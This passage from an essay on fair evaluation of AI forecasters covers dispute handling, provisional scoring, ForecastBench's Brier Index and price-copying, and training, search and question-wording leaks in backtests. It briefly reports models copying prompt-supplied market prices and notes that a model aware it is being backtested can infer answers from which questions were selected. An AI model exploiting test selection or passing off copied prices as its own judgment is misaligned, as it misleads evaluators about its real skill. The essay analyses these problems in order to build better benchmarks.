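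The question about Strategy's bitcoin sale fails this test. The dispute arose only because the company did sell and disclosed the sale late. If the company had not sold, the question would have resolved No without dispute, and an evaluator would have kept it. Leaving it out of the main comparison is still reasonable, but the evaluator should also report scores that include it.

Forecasters can gain more directly where they are allowed to challenge outcomes, because a developer has an incentive to report flaws only in the questions its system got wrong. Suppose B gave a probability of 0.2 to three events that happened, and A gave them 0.4. If B's developer gets those three questions annulled, B's average on the undisputed questions falls from 0.124 to 0.1157 and A's from 0.120 to 0.1161. B then takes the lead, even if all three challenges were justified. An evaluator can reduce this advantage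 by sending challenged questions to the blind panel instead of annulling them, and by looking equally hard for flaws in a random sample of unchallenged questions.

Cancelling a question in a prediction market also reverses every trade, including those of people who correctly predicted a price movement and had already sold. The Manifold post warns that this makes traders less motivated. AI systems don't lose motivation this way, but their developers might if many of the hardest questions are cancelled.

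### Publishing a range

Because the policy can change the winner, the evaluator should publish how the ranking depends on the disputed outcomes. In the example, each additional Yes adds 0.80 to A's total score and 0.20 to B's.

| Disputed questions that resolve Yes | A's average | B's average | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1145 | 0.1258 | A by 0.0113 |
| 3 | 0.1265 | 0.1288 | A by 0.0023 |
| 4 | 0.1305 | 0.1298 | B by 0.0007 |
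| 10 | 0.1545 | 0.1358 | B by 0.0187 |

The note beside the ranking could be short.

> A leads by 0.004 on the 190 undisputed questions. When the ten disputed questions are included, A leads if three or fewer resolve Yes, and B leads if four or more do.

The width of the range is the sum of 2 × |a − b| over the disputed questions, divided by the total number of questions. Here that is 10 × 0.6 ÷ 200, or 0.03. The evaluator can calculate it before the disputes are settled. If it is smaller than the gap between the systems, the disputes can't change their order, and nobody needs to spend 11 hours on a panel.

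A panel can narrow the range. The five judges agreed unanimously on four of the ten questions, one Yes and three No. If the evaluator accepts those answers, between one and seven questions can resolve Yes, and the result ranges from A leading by 0.0083 to B leading by 0.0097. The evaluator can also treat each question's share of Yes votes as the chance that it should resolve Yes. A then has a 47% chance of leading and B has a 53% chance, even though A had the slightly better average with soft outcomes. B leads more often, but many of its leads are very small. With the ten questions in dispute, the comparison is a tie.

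With more than two systems, a program can score every combination of answers to the disputed questions (1,024 for ten questions) and report the best and worst rank each system reaches. In another field, *SALUS* (2026) examined how errors affect the ranking on BIRD, a benchmark in which AI systems translate ordinary questions into database queries. It estimated that 37% of the reference answers in part of the benchmark were wrong. With that many errors, the ranking could not reliably separate the top system from any of the next 20.

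The range reflects only uncertainty about the disputed outcomes. Two systems of equal skill would also score differently by chance over 200 questions, so the evaluator needs to publish an ordinary confidence interval as well.

### Choosing the policy in advance

An evaluator who sees the four results in the table of policies before choosing a policy can decide who wins, and could defend either choice in good faith. Choosing question by question gives even more freedom. If the evaluator uses the panel's majority answers but annuls some questions as too unclear, keeping only the four questions answered Yes puts B ahead by 0.0054, while keeping only the six answered No puts A ahead by 0.0085.

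The scoring rules should therefore specify, before anyone forecasts, what counts as a disputed question, who will judge it and how the judges' votes become a score. For Polymarket questions, a workable definition of a disputed question is any that went to a binding vote, plus any on which the platform clarified its rules after the deadline. Forecasters need to read the scoring rules because they change the best forecast. In a backtest the outcomes and disputes already exist, so the evaluator should write down the scoring rules and the list of disputed questions before running any model.

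Under a reasonable set of rules, the evaluator would accept the official outcome unless the question is on the disputed list, and send listed questions to a blind panel. It would score forecasts on those questions against the panel's answer if the judges are unanimous, and against the share of votes for each answer if they are not. It would annul a question only for a flaw that would have cancelled it whatever happened. Some disputes will still fall outside the rules. Someone who has not seen the forecasts should decide these, and the evaluator should publish the ranking with and without those decisions.

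## Scoring before all the outcomes are known

Evaluators often want a ranking before every question has reached its deadline. They can end up ranking the worst forecaster first if they take the easiest approach, which is to score the questions that have already resolved and add the rest later.

### Why early answers mislead

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions of the form "Will this happen by 31 December?", about unrelated events that each have a 20% chance. Twenty of the events happen during the year, ten of them by 30 June. One system always answers 20%, the correct probability, and another always answers 90%.

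On 30 June the resolver has entered Yes for the ten events that have happened. The other 90 questions are still open, because nobody can enter a No until the year is over. On the ten resolved questions, the 90% system has a Brier score of 0.01 and the 20% system has 0.64. On all 100 questions at the end of the year, the 90% system scores 0.65 and the 20% system scores 0.16.

Even with 10,000 questions, the June ranking would be just as wrong, and it would look more certain. Early outcomes can also be biased towards No. For example, a question on whether a ceasefire will hold until December can resolve early only if the ceasefire breaks. In both cases, early results favour forecasters who overestimated the chance of change.

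Paleka and colleagues recommend backtesting only on questions for which the evaluator could verify every possible answer at the time of scoring. On 30 June, none of the 100 questions would qualify, including the ten that have already resolved.

An evaluator breaks this rule by collecting all the questions that resolved within some period. Halawi and colleagues did this in 2024 with questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. That collection included questions like "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way. In a dataset that Tao et al. published in 2025 (not ForecastGym), at least 10% of the questions were trivial to forecast for someone who knew when they had resolved.

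A few such questions can change a system's average score a lot. If 3.8% of a benchmark's questions are early Yes cases, a system that gives them 90% scores 0.024 better on the overall average than one that gives them 20%. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute estimate that the best language models improve by less than that in a year, about 0.016 on ForecastBench.

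A model can also exploit the selection if it knows that it is being backtested. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 test, the model can infer that the answer is No without knowing that she died.

To avoid both problems, an evaluator should select questions by their deadlines rather than by when they resolved. Waiting a little after the deadline also helps, because news reports may establish a Yes within hours, while confirming a No may take until an official table appears. Scoring on 1 January would therefore bring back some of the bias.

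### The price as a stand-in for the truth

Waiting for deadlines excludes many questions, including most long-term ones. For questions that people trade on, an evaluator can instead use the current market price as a provisional answer. Karger and colleagues did this in the original design of ForecastBench. Until a platform resolved a question, they scored each forecast by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast on the previous day. Once it did, they replaced that score with one based on the resolution. They reasoned that crowd forecasts tend to move toward the truth as a question's end approaches.

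In the example, ten more events will happen among the 90 open questions, so a well-informed market would price each question at about 11% on 30 June.

| When and how the evaluator scores | Always 90% | Always 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June, only the ten resolved questions | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 30 June, all 100, with the price standing in for missing outcomes | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 31 December, all 100 | 0.65 | 0.16 |

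The provisional scores rank the two systems correctly, and the gap between the systems is 0.49 in both June and December. The price acts like a soft outcome for a disputed question, so a provisional score is lower than a final one and can be compared only with other provisional scores on the same questions.

The method relies on prices being right on average. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. Long-dated contracts need extra care because traders have a weak incentive to correct a price that is slightly off. Someone who buys a contract at 95 cents and waits ten years for a dollar earns very little.

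Provisional scores also can't show that a forecaster knows more than the market. If the price of an open question is 20% but the true chance is 50%, a system that answers 50% gets a provisional score of 0.09, and one that copies the price gets zero. Once such questions resolve, the first will average 0.25 and the second 0.34.

The current ForecastBench leaderboard seems to leave out market questions that are still open. *The Copier Line* (2026), by the pseudonymous forum author Dominus, reproduces the superforecasters' published market score from the 57 of their market questions that have resolved. The superforecasters answered 90 market questions in July 2024, so 33 were still open two years later.

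If the leaderboard counts market questions as they resolve, the bias toward early answers can return. A question in the September 2025 round asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. It could be scored before 2030 only if the answer was Yes. Dominus doesn't report how many of the resolved questions ended before their deadlines, so we can't estimate the effect. The Institute could estimate it by recalculating the ranking with only the questions whose deadlines have passed.

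### How ForecastBench calculates a score

Each ForecastBench round now has 250 market questions, from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and 250 dataset questions. A program writes the dataset questions from templates, using sources such as Wikipedia, Yahoo! Finance and a database of political violence. A typical one is whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher on a given date than it is today. For each dataset question, forecasters give a probability for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Most dataset questions satisfy Paleka's rule because they cannot resolve as either yes or no before the date being forecast.

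The Institute weights the market and dataset scores equally, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 resolved dataset forecasts. A few surprising market outcomes can therefore shift the overall score.

Systems that joined at different times have answered different questions, so the Institute adjusts their scores for difficulty, as Bastani and colleagues explain. For market questions on the main leaderboard, it measures difficulty by the market's Brier score and subtracts that from the forecaster's score. Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute uses everyone's scores to fit a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together.

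For example, the superforecasters' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 questions, and the market price had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. A negative number means they beat the market. The Institute then adds the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, to get their market score of 0.0596.

Finally, the Institute converts the result into the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). The superforecasters' 0.0596 becomes 75.6, the same index a forecaster would get by giving 75.6% to everything that happens and 24.4% to everything that doesn't. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right. Someone who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right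 side of 50% every time but has an index of 51.

Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score. A reader pointed out that it isn't, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error. On a single question, a forecaster who believes the probability is 60% has an expected index of 52 if they report 60%, and 60 if they report 100%. This incentive to exaggerate disappears over many questions, because the Institute applies the formula to an average. On 100 independent questions of this kind, a forecaster who reported 60% each time would get about 51, and one who reported 100% would get about 37. The Institute says the ranking is unaffected.

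A larger practical problem is that the index changes over time even for forecasters who make no new forecasts. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts date from July 2024 and their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173. The index fell because newer questions were harder, which raised the market's average Brier score by 37%. Adjusted scores are therefore better for comparing results from different months.

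### How well a copied price does

The Institute draws each round's questions ten days before the forecasts are due, and it includes market prices from the day of the draw in the question set. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues reported that several models were copying these prices. GPT-4.5, then the best model on market questions, gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Comparing such a model with human forecasters is circular, since the prices are human forecasts. Leaving the price out of the prompt only partly solves this, because a system with a search tool may find it anyway.

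Using 423,396 resolved market forecasts from ForecastBench, Dominus calculated that a pure copier would score 70.9. The table shows this score along with other market scores from August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copy of the ten-day-old price in the question set | 70.9 |
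| Copy of the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Best AI system, from the company Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The first two rows come from paired runs on the same questions. The models did better in 29 of 30 runs when they saw the price, typically by about 16 points. But they would have done better still by submitting the price unchanged, so on average their adjustments made the forecasts worse.

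Dominus also tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. With that many tests, some entries will seem to beat the market by luck, so Dominus applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

This comparison is slightly harsher than Dominus's summary, which describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown. The test uses adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the price on the due date. That price is ten days newer and has a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the price in the question set. The test could therefore count an entry as worse even if it copied the older price exactly. By a simpler count, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard (75%) had an index no higher than the 70.9 a copier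 would get.

The published formulas reproduce 70.9, 72.3 and 75.6 from Dominus's inputs, and 75.6 matches the official leaderboard. The average market score of 0.0769 also agrees with the value that the leaderboard implies. The 442 and the zero are harder to check because they depend on the full data files and on repeated random resampling. Dominus has published the code, so others can rerun it.

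Two forecasters came close to beating the market. Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.0220 (uncorrected p = 0.004), and the superforecaster median had −0.0173 (uncorrected p = 0.017). Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are fair for these two because other people had singled them out earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Institute singled out because its system already ranked first on much the same data.

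A system can match the market price closely without copying it. About half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster would be close to the price on those. Some of the top 30 entries are within half a percentage point of the price on more than 40% of questions, but their developers have not published what information they used.

A system's forecasts may contain information that the market price lacks, even if they score worse than the price. Suppose the price is 50% on two questions, and a system forecasts 100% on the one that resolves Yes and 75% on the one that resolves No. Its average Brier score is 0.281, worse than the market's 0.25. But the midpoints between the system's forecasts and the price, 75% and 62.5%, score 0.227, better than either. An evaluator can run this test on a whole benchmark by checking whether mixing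 in a system's forecasts improves on the price alone.

The company Vaticinus examined this kind of added information over 25 ForecastBench rounds in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). It found that leading models added almost nothing, while the superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round they entered. That agrees with Dominus's results for most entries, but the preprint came out two weeks before Cassi's system appeared at the top of the market rankings.

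### The dispute over parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The best system overall was Cassi's, which searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The Institute tested the hypothesis that this system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41, so the data gave no good reason to reject it. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

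The Institute cautioned that the superforecasters' predictions dated from 2024, that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, and that the results could change as more questions resolved. It concluded that the evidence fitted parity better than AI superiority. Even that conclusion is generous, because a high p-value can also mean that the test has too little data to tell the forecasters apart.

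Good Judgment replied a week later. The company sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in human forecasters being better. Its arguments therefore need checking, but several hold up.

Good Judgment's main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that the Institute compared constantly improving AI systems with forecasts that humans made once, two years earlier. The Institute had acknowledged this. It matters because no recent AI system answered the questions that the superforecasters did, so the whole comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. The age of the forecasts doesn't make them worse, since the Institute scores them only on the questions that superforecasters answered at the time.

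For market questions, that adjustment amounts to comparing each side's lead over the market. Cassi's entry is dated 10 May 2026, so the questions behind its August score had all resolved within about three months, while the superforecasters' questions had two years. Beating the market by the same margin may be harder in one set than in the other, especially if many of Cassi's questions resolved before their deadlines. Dominus checked one possible distortion, the mix of certain and uncertain prices, and found that correcting for it would change the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

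Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although earlier research found that teams do better. This is partly wrong, because Karger and colleagues describe a nine-day exercise in which 39 superforecasters worked individually until about halfway, then saw and discussed each other's forecasts. But each question received only about eight forecasts. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment says that even its most basic projects use at least 16 people, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. ForecastBench probably doesn't measure the best that a well-organised human team can do.

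A third complaint is about the choice of questions. The Institute treats market questions as a better test of human-like judgment, but its examples included whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, which Good Judgment points out anyone can answer from climate data. The objection is fair, but it also makes the humans' earlier lead on market questions less meaningful. Good Judgment had promoted that lead in April as evidence that humans do better on the problems its clients care about.

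Good Judgment said that nobody had examined whether the top systems were forecasting independently or repackaging market prices. Dominus's analysis, published four weeks later, partly answers this. Copying the price in the question set would have given Cassi a score of 70.9 instead of 76.6, so its system seems to do more than copy that price, though its lead over the market may be partly luck.

As further evidence, Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, their forecast scored 0.0064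 better than the market's on that question. The Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so gains this small are weak evidence of skill.

Good Judgment's reply also mentioned that professionals on Metaculus had beaten the bots "by a large margin" in its quarterly contests. That was true until mid-2025, but by summer 2026 the lead had shrunk so much that Wilson gives the difference a p-value of 0.935. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. Metaculus collects new human forecasts every season, so its human baseline isn't old like ForecastBench's. Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* questions claims of parity that rest on backtests, because many of the underlying studies report leaks.

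The Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. On 19 November, Alexander, who had recently spoken to people at the Institute, still cited the July announcement as the evidence from ForecastBench.

A new round would give humans and current AI systems the same questions, but it may not show which side forecasts better. On the 57 resolved market questions, the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market is about 0.034 wide, while the gap between them and Cassi is 0.005. If the two sides are compared only by their leads over the market, narrowing the interval to ±0.005 would take roughly 650 resolved questions. Comparing them directly on shared questions should take fewer, because a surprising outcome affects both sides' scores.

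### Questions that take years to resolve

Some of the ForecastBench forecasts from July 2024 are about dates in 2034. An evaluator who wants to judge long-range forecasters sooner can score them on the questions that have already resolved. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds the superforecasters and experts equally accurate overall.

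Interim scores like these can show that a forecaster misjudges the next few years. They are much weaker evidence about its forecasts for the rest of the century, because long-range forecasting may take different skills and rare disasters produce almost no data. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 5%, their Brier scores differ by only 0.0024 when it doesn't happen. A few dozen such questions without a catastrophe can't show which forecaster was right. Each time horizon also needs its own interim score, because otherwise the short-term questions, which resolve first, will dominate the average.

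Consistency checks need no outcomes. The evaluator asks a system several related questions and tests whether the answers obey the laws of probability. The chances of an event and of its opposite must add up to 100%. The chance that two events both happen must equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. An event can't be less likely to happen by 2035 than by 2030, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035.

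Suppose a system gives a 40% chance that the River Osk will rise above 4 metres before 2030 and a 30% chance that it will do so before 2035. Replacing both answers with 35% would improve its total Brier score whatever the outcome.

| What happens | 40% and 30% | 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| The river rises above 4 metres before 2030 | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| It first does so between 2030 and 2035 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
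| It does not do so before 2035 | 0.250 | 0.245 |

So the evaluator can show in 2026, before the outcome for the river is known, that the system's answers are worse than they need to be. The same kind of check works for conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists first among the open problems for AI forecasters. Many of the conditions in such forecasts never come true.

But a system that answers 50% to both river questions, and to their opposites, would pass these checks without providing any information about the outcomes. Researchers have found that language models with more consistent answers also tend to have better Brier scores, but the strength of this link varies widely between checks, and the evidence comes from questions that had already resolved. Training a system to pass the checks could also weaken the link, by making its answers more consistent but no more accurate. Evaluators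 can use failed checks to find faults in a system, but should not rank systems by how many checks they pass.

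## How a model can already know the answer

A backtest is fair only if the answers haven't reached the system being tested. They can reach it through the model's training, text the developer adds to every conversation, a search tool, or the wording and selection of the questions.

### Training and the stated cutoff

Most developers state a training cutoff, the date when the training data is supposed to end. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish this date to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, and don't guarantee it as a clean boundary for tests. The date may cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then train the model further, for example on people's preferences among its answers, and this newer material can contain later news. Some developers, such as Mistral, state no cutoff.

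Paleka and colleagues give an example involving the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a stated training cutoff of October 2023. The model replied that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. But when the system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. The meeting was not announced until 8 November. This suggests a leak but doesn't prove one. In October, newspapers had already discussed a possible visit, and the model may have guessed the date.

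A model's later training can run well past its original cutoff. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, started from a Qwen model released in April 2026 and trained it to forecast, using live web searches, until 25 August. They correctly tested it on later questions, from 31 August onwards. But a backtest on events from June 2026, chosen because they fall after the original model's cutoff, would cover a period the trained model may have read about during its later training.

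Training on forecasting questions has a similar problem. A model that has learned the answer to "Who will win the election?" has a large advantage on "Who will win the primaries?" Developers can avoid this by sorting the training questions by date, but Paleka and colleagues warn that the model then learns to predict only a short way ahead.

System prompts can also add facts that the training data lacked. In 2025, the prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly told the model that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025, although its stated cutoff was November 2024. Evaluators can avoid some of this by using the developer's API instead of the app, but the software around a model may still add text. OpenAI's Codex tool, for example, includes the date of the run, so a model asked to answer as if it were July may also be given an October date.

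### The release date and the cost of a buffer

The release date is a safer boundary than the cutoff, because developers rarely change a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) after releasing it. But the evaluator needs the release date of the exact version. DeepSeek, for example, released previews of its V4 models and later released newer versions.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) lists cutoff dates for recent models, using the developers' stated dates where available and estimates otherwise.

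| Model | Released | Training cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | April 2026 (stated) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | June 2026 (stated) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | Early 2026 (estimate) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Early 2026 (estimate) |
| GLM 5.3 | August 2026 | Late 2025 (estimate, for the base model) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Early 2026 (estimate) |

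The gap between cutoff and release is five months for the GPT-6 models and three for Claude Opus 5.5. It was ten months for the version of GPT-4o that Paleka and colleagues tested. They suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, but note that with such short gaps this may be the same as using the release date.

Suppose an evaluator tests Claude Opus 5.5 on 1 December 2026. If they trust the June cutoff, they can use questions asked and decided in the five months since 1 July. Adding a three-month buffer leaves only October and November, the same two months as starting from the release date. For GPT-6 Astra, the stated cutoff leaves seven months of questions, the buffer leaves four, and the release date leaves two. Compared with the release date, the buffer adds no months for Claude Opus 5.5 and two for GPT-6 Astra, but Astra could already know the answers from those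 two months because they precede its release.

If questions arrive at a steady rate, using two months of them instead of five gives the evaluator 60% fewer outcomes and makes the confidence interval around the average score about 1.6 times as wide. It also limits forecasts to at most two months ahead, and the evaluator has to start waiting again with each new model release.

### What a search tool can bring back

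A forecaster with a search tool can find the answer even if its training data doesn't contain it. Search engines let users restrict results by date, but publishers edit pages without changing the date, and an old article may appear beside new headlines or comments. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic-bomb survivors, with results limited to January through September 2024. One page was dated 14 January 2024 but mentioned the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October.

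Databases have the same problem. In 2002 the energy company Enron substantially revised its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer give the original figures. A model backtested as of 2000 could therefore receive figures that no investor had at the time.

Search rankings can leak information about later events even when every page is old. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works, although the date had no strong connection with American politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which would hint to a model forecasting events in Wuhan in a backtest that the institute was going to matter. Paleka and colleagues also searched for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, and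 found nothing unusual. They can't see how the engine ranks pages, so the leak is strongly suspected but not confirmed.

Models can also pick up other people's forecasts from training data or a search, even if the evaluator leaves the market price out of the prompt. Traders on Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and many had explained their reasoning. Blocking prediction-market sites helps, but newspapers also quote the odds. Paleka and colleagues propose giving every system the market price and measuring how much each system improves on that price. The evaluator must then supply the price as of the forecast date, because a price from after the event may reveal the answer.

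### Questions that contain the answer

Questions written after the event can reveal what happened. Paleka and colleagues criticise a 2025 benchmark, Daily Oracle, that generated questions from news articles. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would ask that without having read the report. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on some of the benchmark's questions and gave it no news. It got more than 80% of the other Yes-or-No questions right, where guessing would get 50%. The same method reached only 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold.

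The choice of questions can also favour the model. According to Wang and colleagues, Ye and colleagues' *Hindcast* kept only markets where Reddit posts from before the close strongly supported the side that later won. Its questions are therefore easier than those a forecaster would have faced at the time.

### The four dates of a disputed question

A disputed question has at least four dates: when the event happened, when it became public, when someone proposed an outcome, and when the outcome became final. A dataset may list only the last one, as with the river market on Polymarket.

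Suppose a prediction market has the question "Will the Marbridge ferry strike end before 1 July 2026?" The union signs a provisional agreement and the ferries start running again, but traders argue over whether that counts as ending the strike. In December an evaluator wants to test a model with a stated cutoff of 30 June, and keeps every question dated after that.

| What happened | Date | If the evaluator sorts by this date |
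|---|---|---|
| The union signs and the ferries run | 24 June | Leaves the question out |
| The local newspaper reports it | 25 June | Leaves the question out |
| Someone proposes Yes, and traders dispute it | 26 June | Leaves the question out |
| The token vote ends and the market records Yes | 2 July | Includes the question as unknown |

If the model answers 95% because the newspaper report was in its training data, its Brier score is 0.0025. But if the voters had decided that a provisional agreement didn't count, the same answer would have scored 0.9025. The training data covered the ferries but not the vote, so leaked information can worsen a score as well as improve it when the dispute is about wording. In either case the score is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

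The date to use is the earliest one on which the public could learn the facts that decide the question. The date of the event can be too strict. One of Wang and colleagues' questions is about British economic growth in the second quarter of 2026. The quarter ended on 30 June, but the statistics office published its first estimate on 13 August, so a model trained on everything published in July could not have read the figure. For a question that resolves No, the date is usually the deadline, unless earlier news, such as a company cancelling the product in question, made a Yes impossible.

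The blockchain doesn't record this date, so somebody has to look for the first report. If they can't determine the exact date, they can follow Nechepurenko, who represents an uncertain time by its earliest and latest possible values rather than its midpoint. A leakage test should use the earliest value. If the newspaper's story is dated 25 June but the union may have announced the deal on its website the night before, the evaluator should use 24 June. If the model's release date falls between the earliest and latest values, it is safest to leave the question out.

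Removing questions one at a time can introduce another bias. Suppose a set of questions opened in January with a deadline of 31 December, and the evaluator removes every question whose event became public before the model's release in September. The remaining set is missing the early Yes answers but has all the No answers, which is the reverse of the bias that early-resolving questions cause. The evaluator can avoid this by setting the as-of date on or after the release date and keeping only questions whose answers were not yet public on that date. A forecaster working on that date would also have known that the event hadn't happened yet, so this selection reveals nothing more. With an as-of date of 1 July, the ferry question would be excluded because its answer was already public, although the market was still open.

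### Live questions that are nearly settled

Even in a live test, the event may already have happened when the forecasters answer. Chai and colleagues list a question on whether the price of the cryptocurrency ether would touch $2,600 at any time between 31 August and 6 September 2026. If it had touched $2,600 on 2 September, a system forecasting on 4 September could have looked up the answer. Another of their examples, from ForecastBench, is whether SpaceX would make more than 14 launches in August. By 30 August, a forecaster could count nearly all of the month's launches.

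On questions that are already settled, a system with a good search tool scores close to zero and one without search may score 0.25, so the test mostly measures access to news. If all the systems can search, the settled questions make the differences between them look smaller. A gap of 0.02 on 50 open questions shrinks to 0.01 when the evaluator adds 50 settled ones that every system gets right.

Chai and colleagues deal with this in Polymarket-Sim, a live test designed to give results in two or three days. Each day they select 30 heavily traded Polymarket events due to resolve the next day. When scoring, they leave out any event whose price had already converged on one outcome by the submission deadline. The filter uses a price that was available before the outcome, so it doesn't favour forecasters who happened to be right. It also removes some surprises, such as an event priced at 97% that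 then fails to happen. An evaluator who copies the method should fix the threshold in advance and use only the price at the deadline, because a price from an hour later may already reflect the result.

In the month-long Kalshi trial by Gu and colleagues, the agent stopped trading three hours before an event resolved, because language models have less of an information advantage near the end. They also excluded markets that Kalshi was due to close more than an hour after the event's true resolution time. They chose these rules to trade well, but the second is also useful in forecasting tests because it removes questions that stay open after the answer exists.

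Long submission windows allow another kind of head start. ForecastBench collects forecasts over 24 hours, so a system that answers in the last hour may have almost a day more news than one that answers in the first. This matters little for an event a year away, but it can be decisive for a question that ends the next morning. Metaculus's 90-minute windows make this advantage much smaller.

### Fixing what the model can read

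One defence is to collect documents in advance and let the model search only those. A page saved before the as-of date can't contain later news, whatever date the publisher puts on it. The search method must also be free of later information. Paleka and colleagues suggest simple word matching or ranking software from before the as-of date, though both may return pages that are less relevant. Wang and colleagues point out that BTF-2, another backtest, orders its saved pages by today's Google rankings, so pages that became important later can rise to the top.

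Filtering live search results gives the model more to read, but the filter can introduce bias. Suppose an article wrongly predicted a candidate's victory and the publisher later added the real result. A filter removes the whole page because of that update, so the model never sees a prediction that would have misled a forecaster at the time, and the model's score is too high. The filter in *Agentic Time Machine* can also distort the evidence because it has access to the question and the correct answer. In one case it withheld a legitimate forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome.

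Another defence is to separate research from forecasting. Bosse and colleagues had agents search the web for each of their 1,499 questions between 21 and 27 October 2025 and saved the results. Other models could then forecast from the saved research later, with the research date given as the current date. This let them include Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released near the end of the year, by giving it GPT-5's research. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini all worked from the same research, so the comparison between them tests judgment. Saved research doesn't protect against leaks through training, so whether Gemini 3 Pro could already know the answer to a question decided before its release still depends on its training cutoff.

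Small differences in research dates can affect scores. Bosse and colleagues tested whether breaking a question into smaller ones improves forecasts, and the Brier score on 500 questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132. But the agents researched the smaller questions two days after the main ones, so fresher news may explain part of the improvement. Many of the questions also covered events from 15 October onwards, so some of those events may have happened before the research began on 21 October.

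In a live test, the evaluator should be able to prove when each forecast was made. Benchmarks such as FutureX and ForecastBench do this by having developers send their forecasts to the organisers before the outcomes exist. A developer who runs a private test can publish a digital fingerprint of the forecast file, which anyone can later compare with the file. The record should include the model version and the times of the last search and the forecast.

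### The *Yesterday's Tomorrows* benchmark

Wang and colleagues combined several of these defences in FABENCH, their October 2026 benchmark. It has 287 yes-or-no questions in nine fields, all set as of 1 July 2026. AI agents wrote 254 and the other 33 came from Polymarket. For questions about regular publications such as company earnings, a fixed rule sets the threshold from figures published before 1 July, so the outcome can't influence it.

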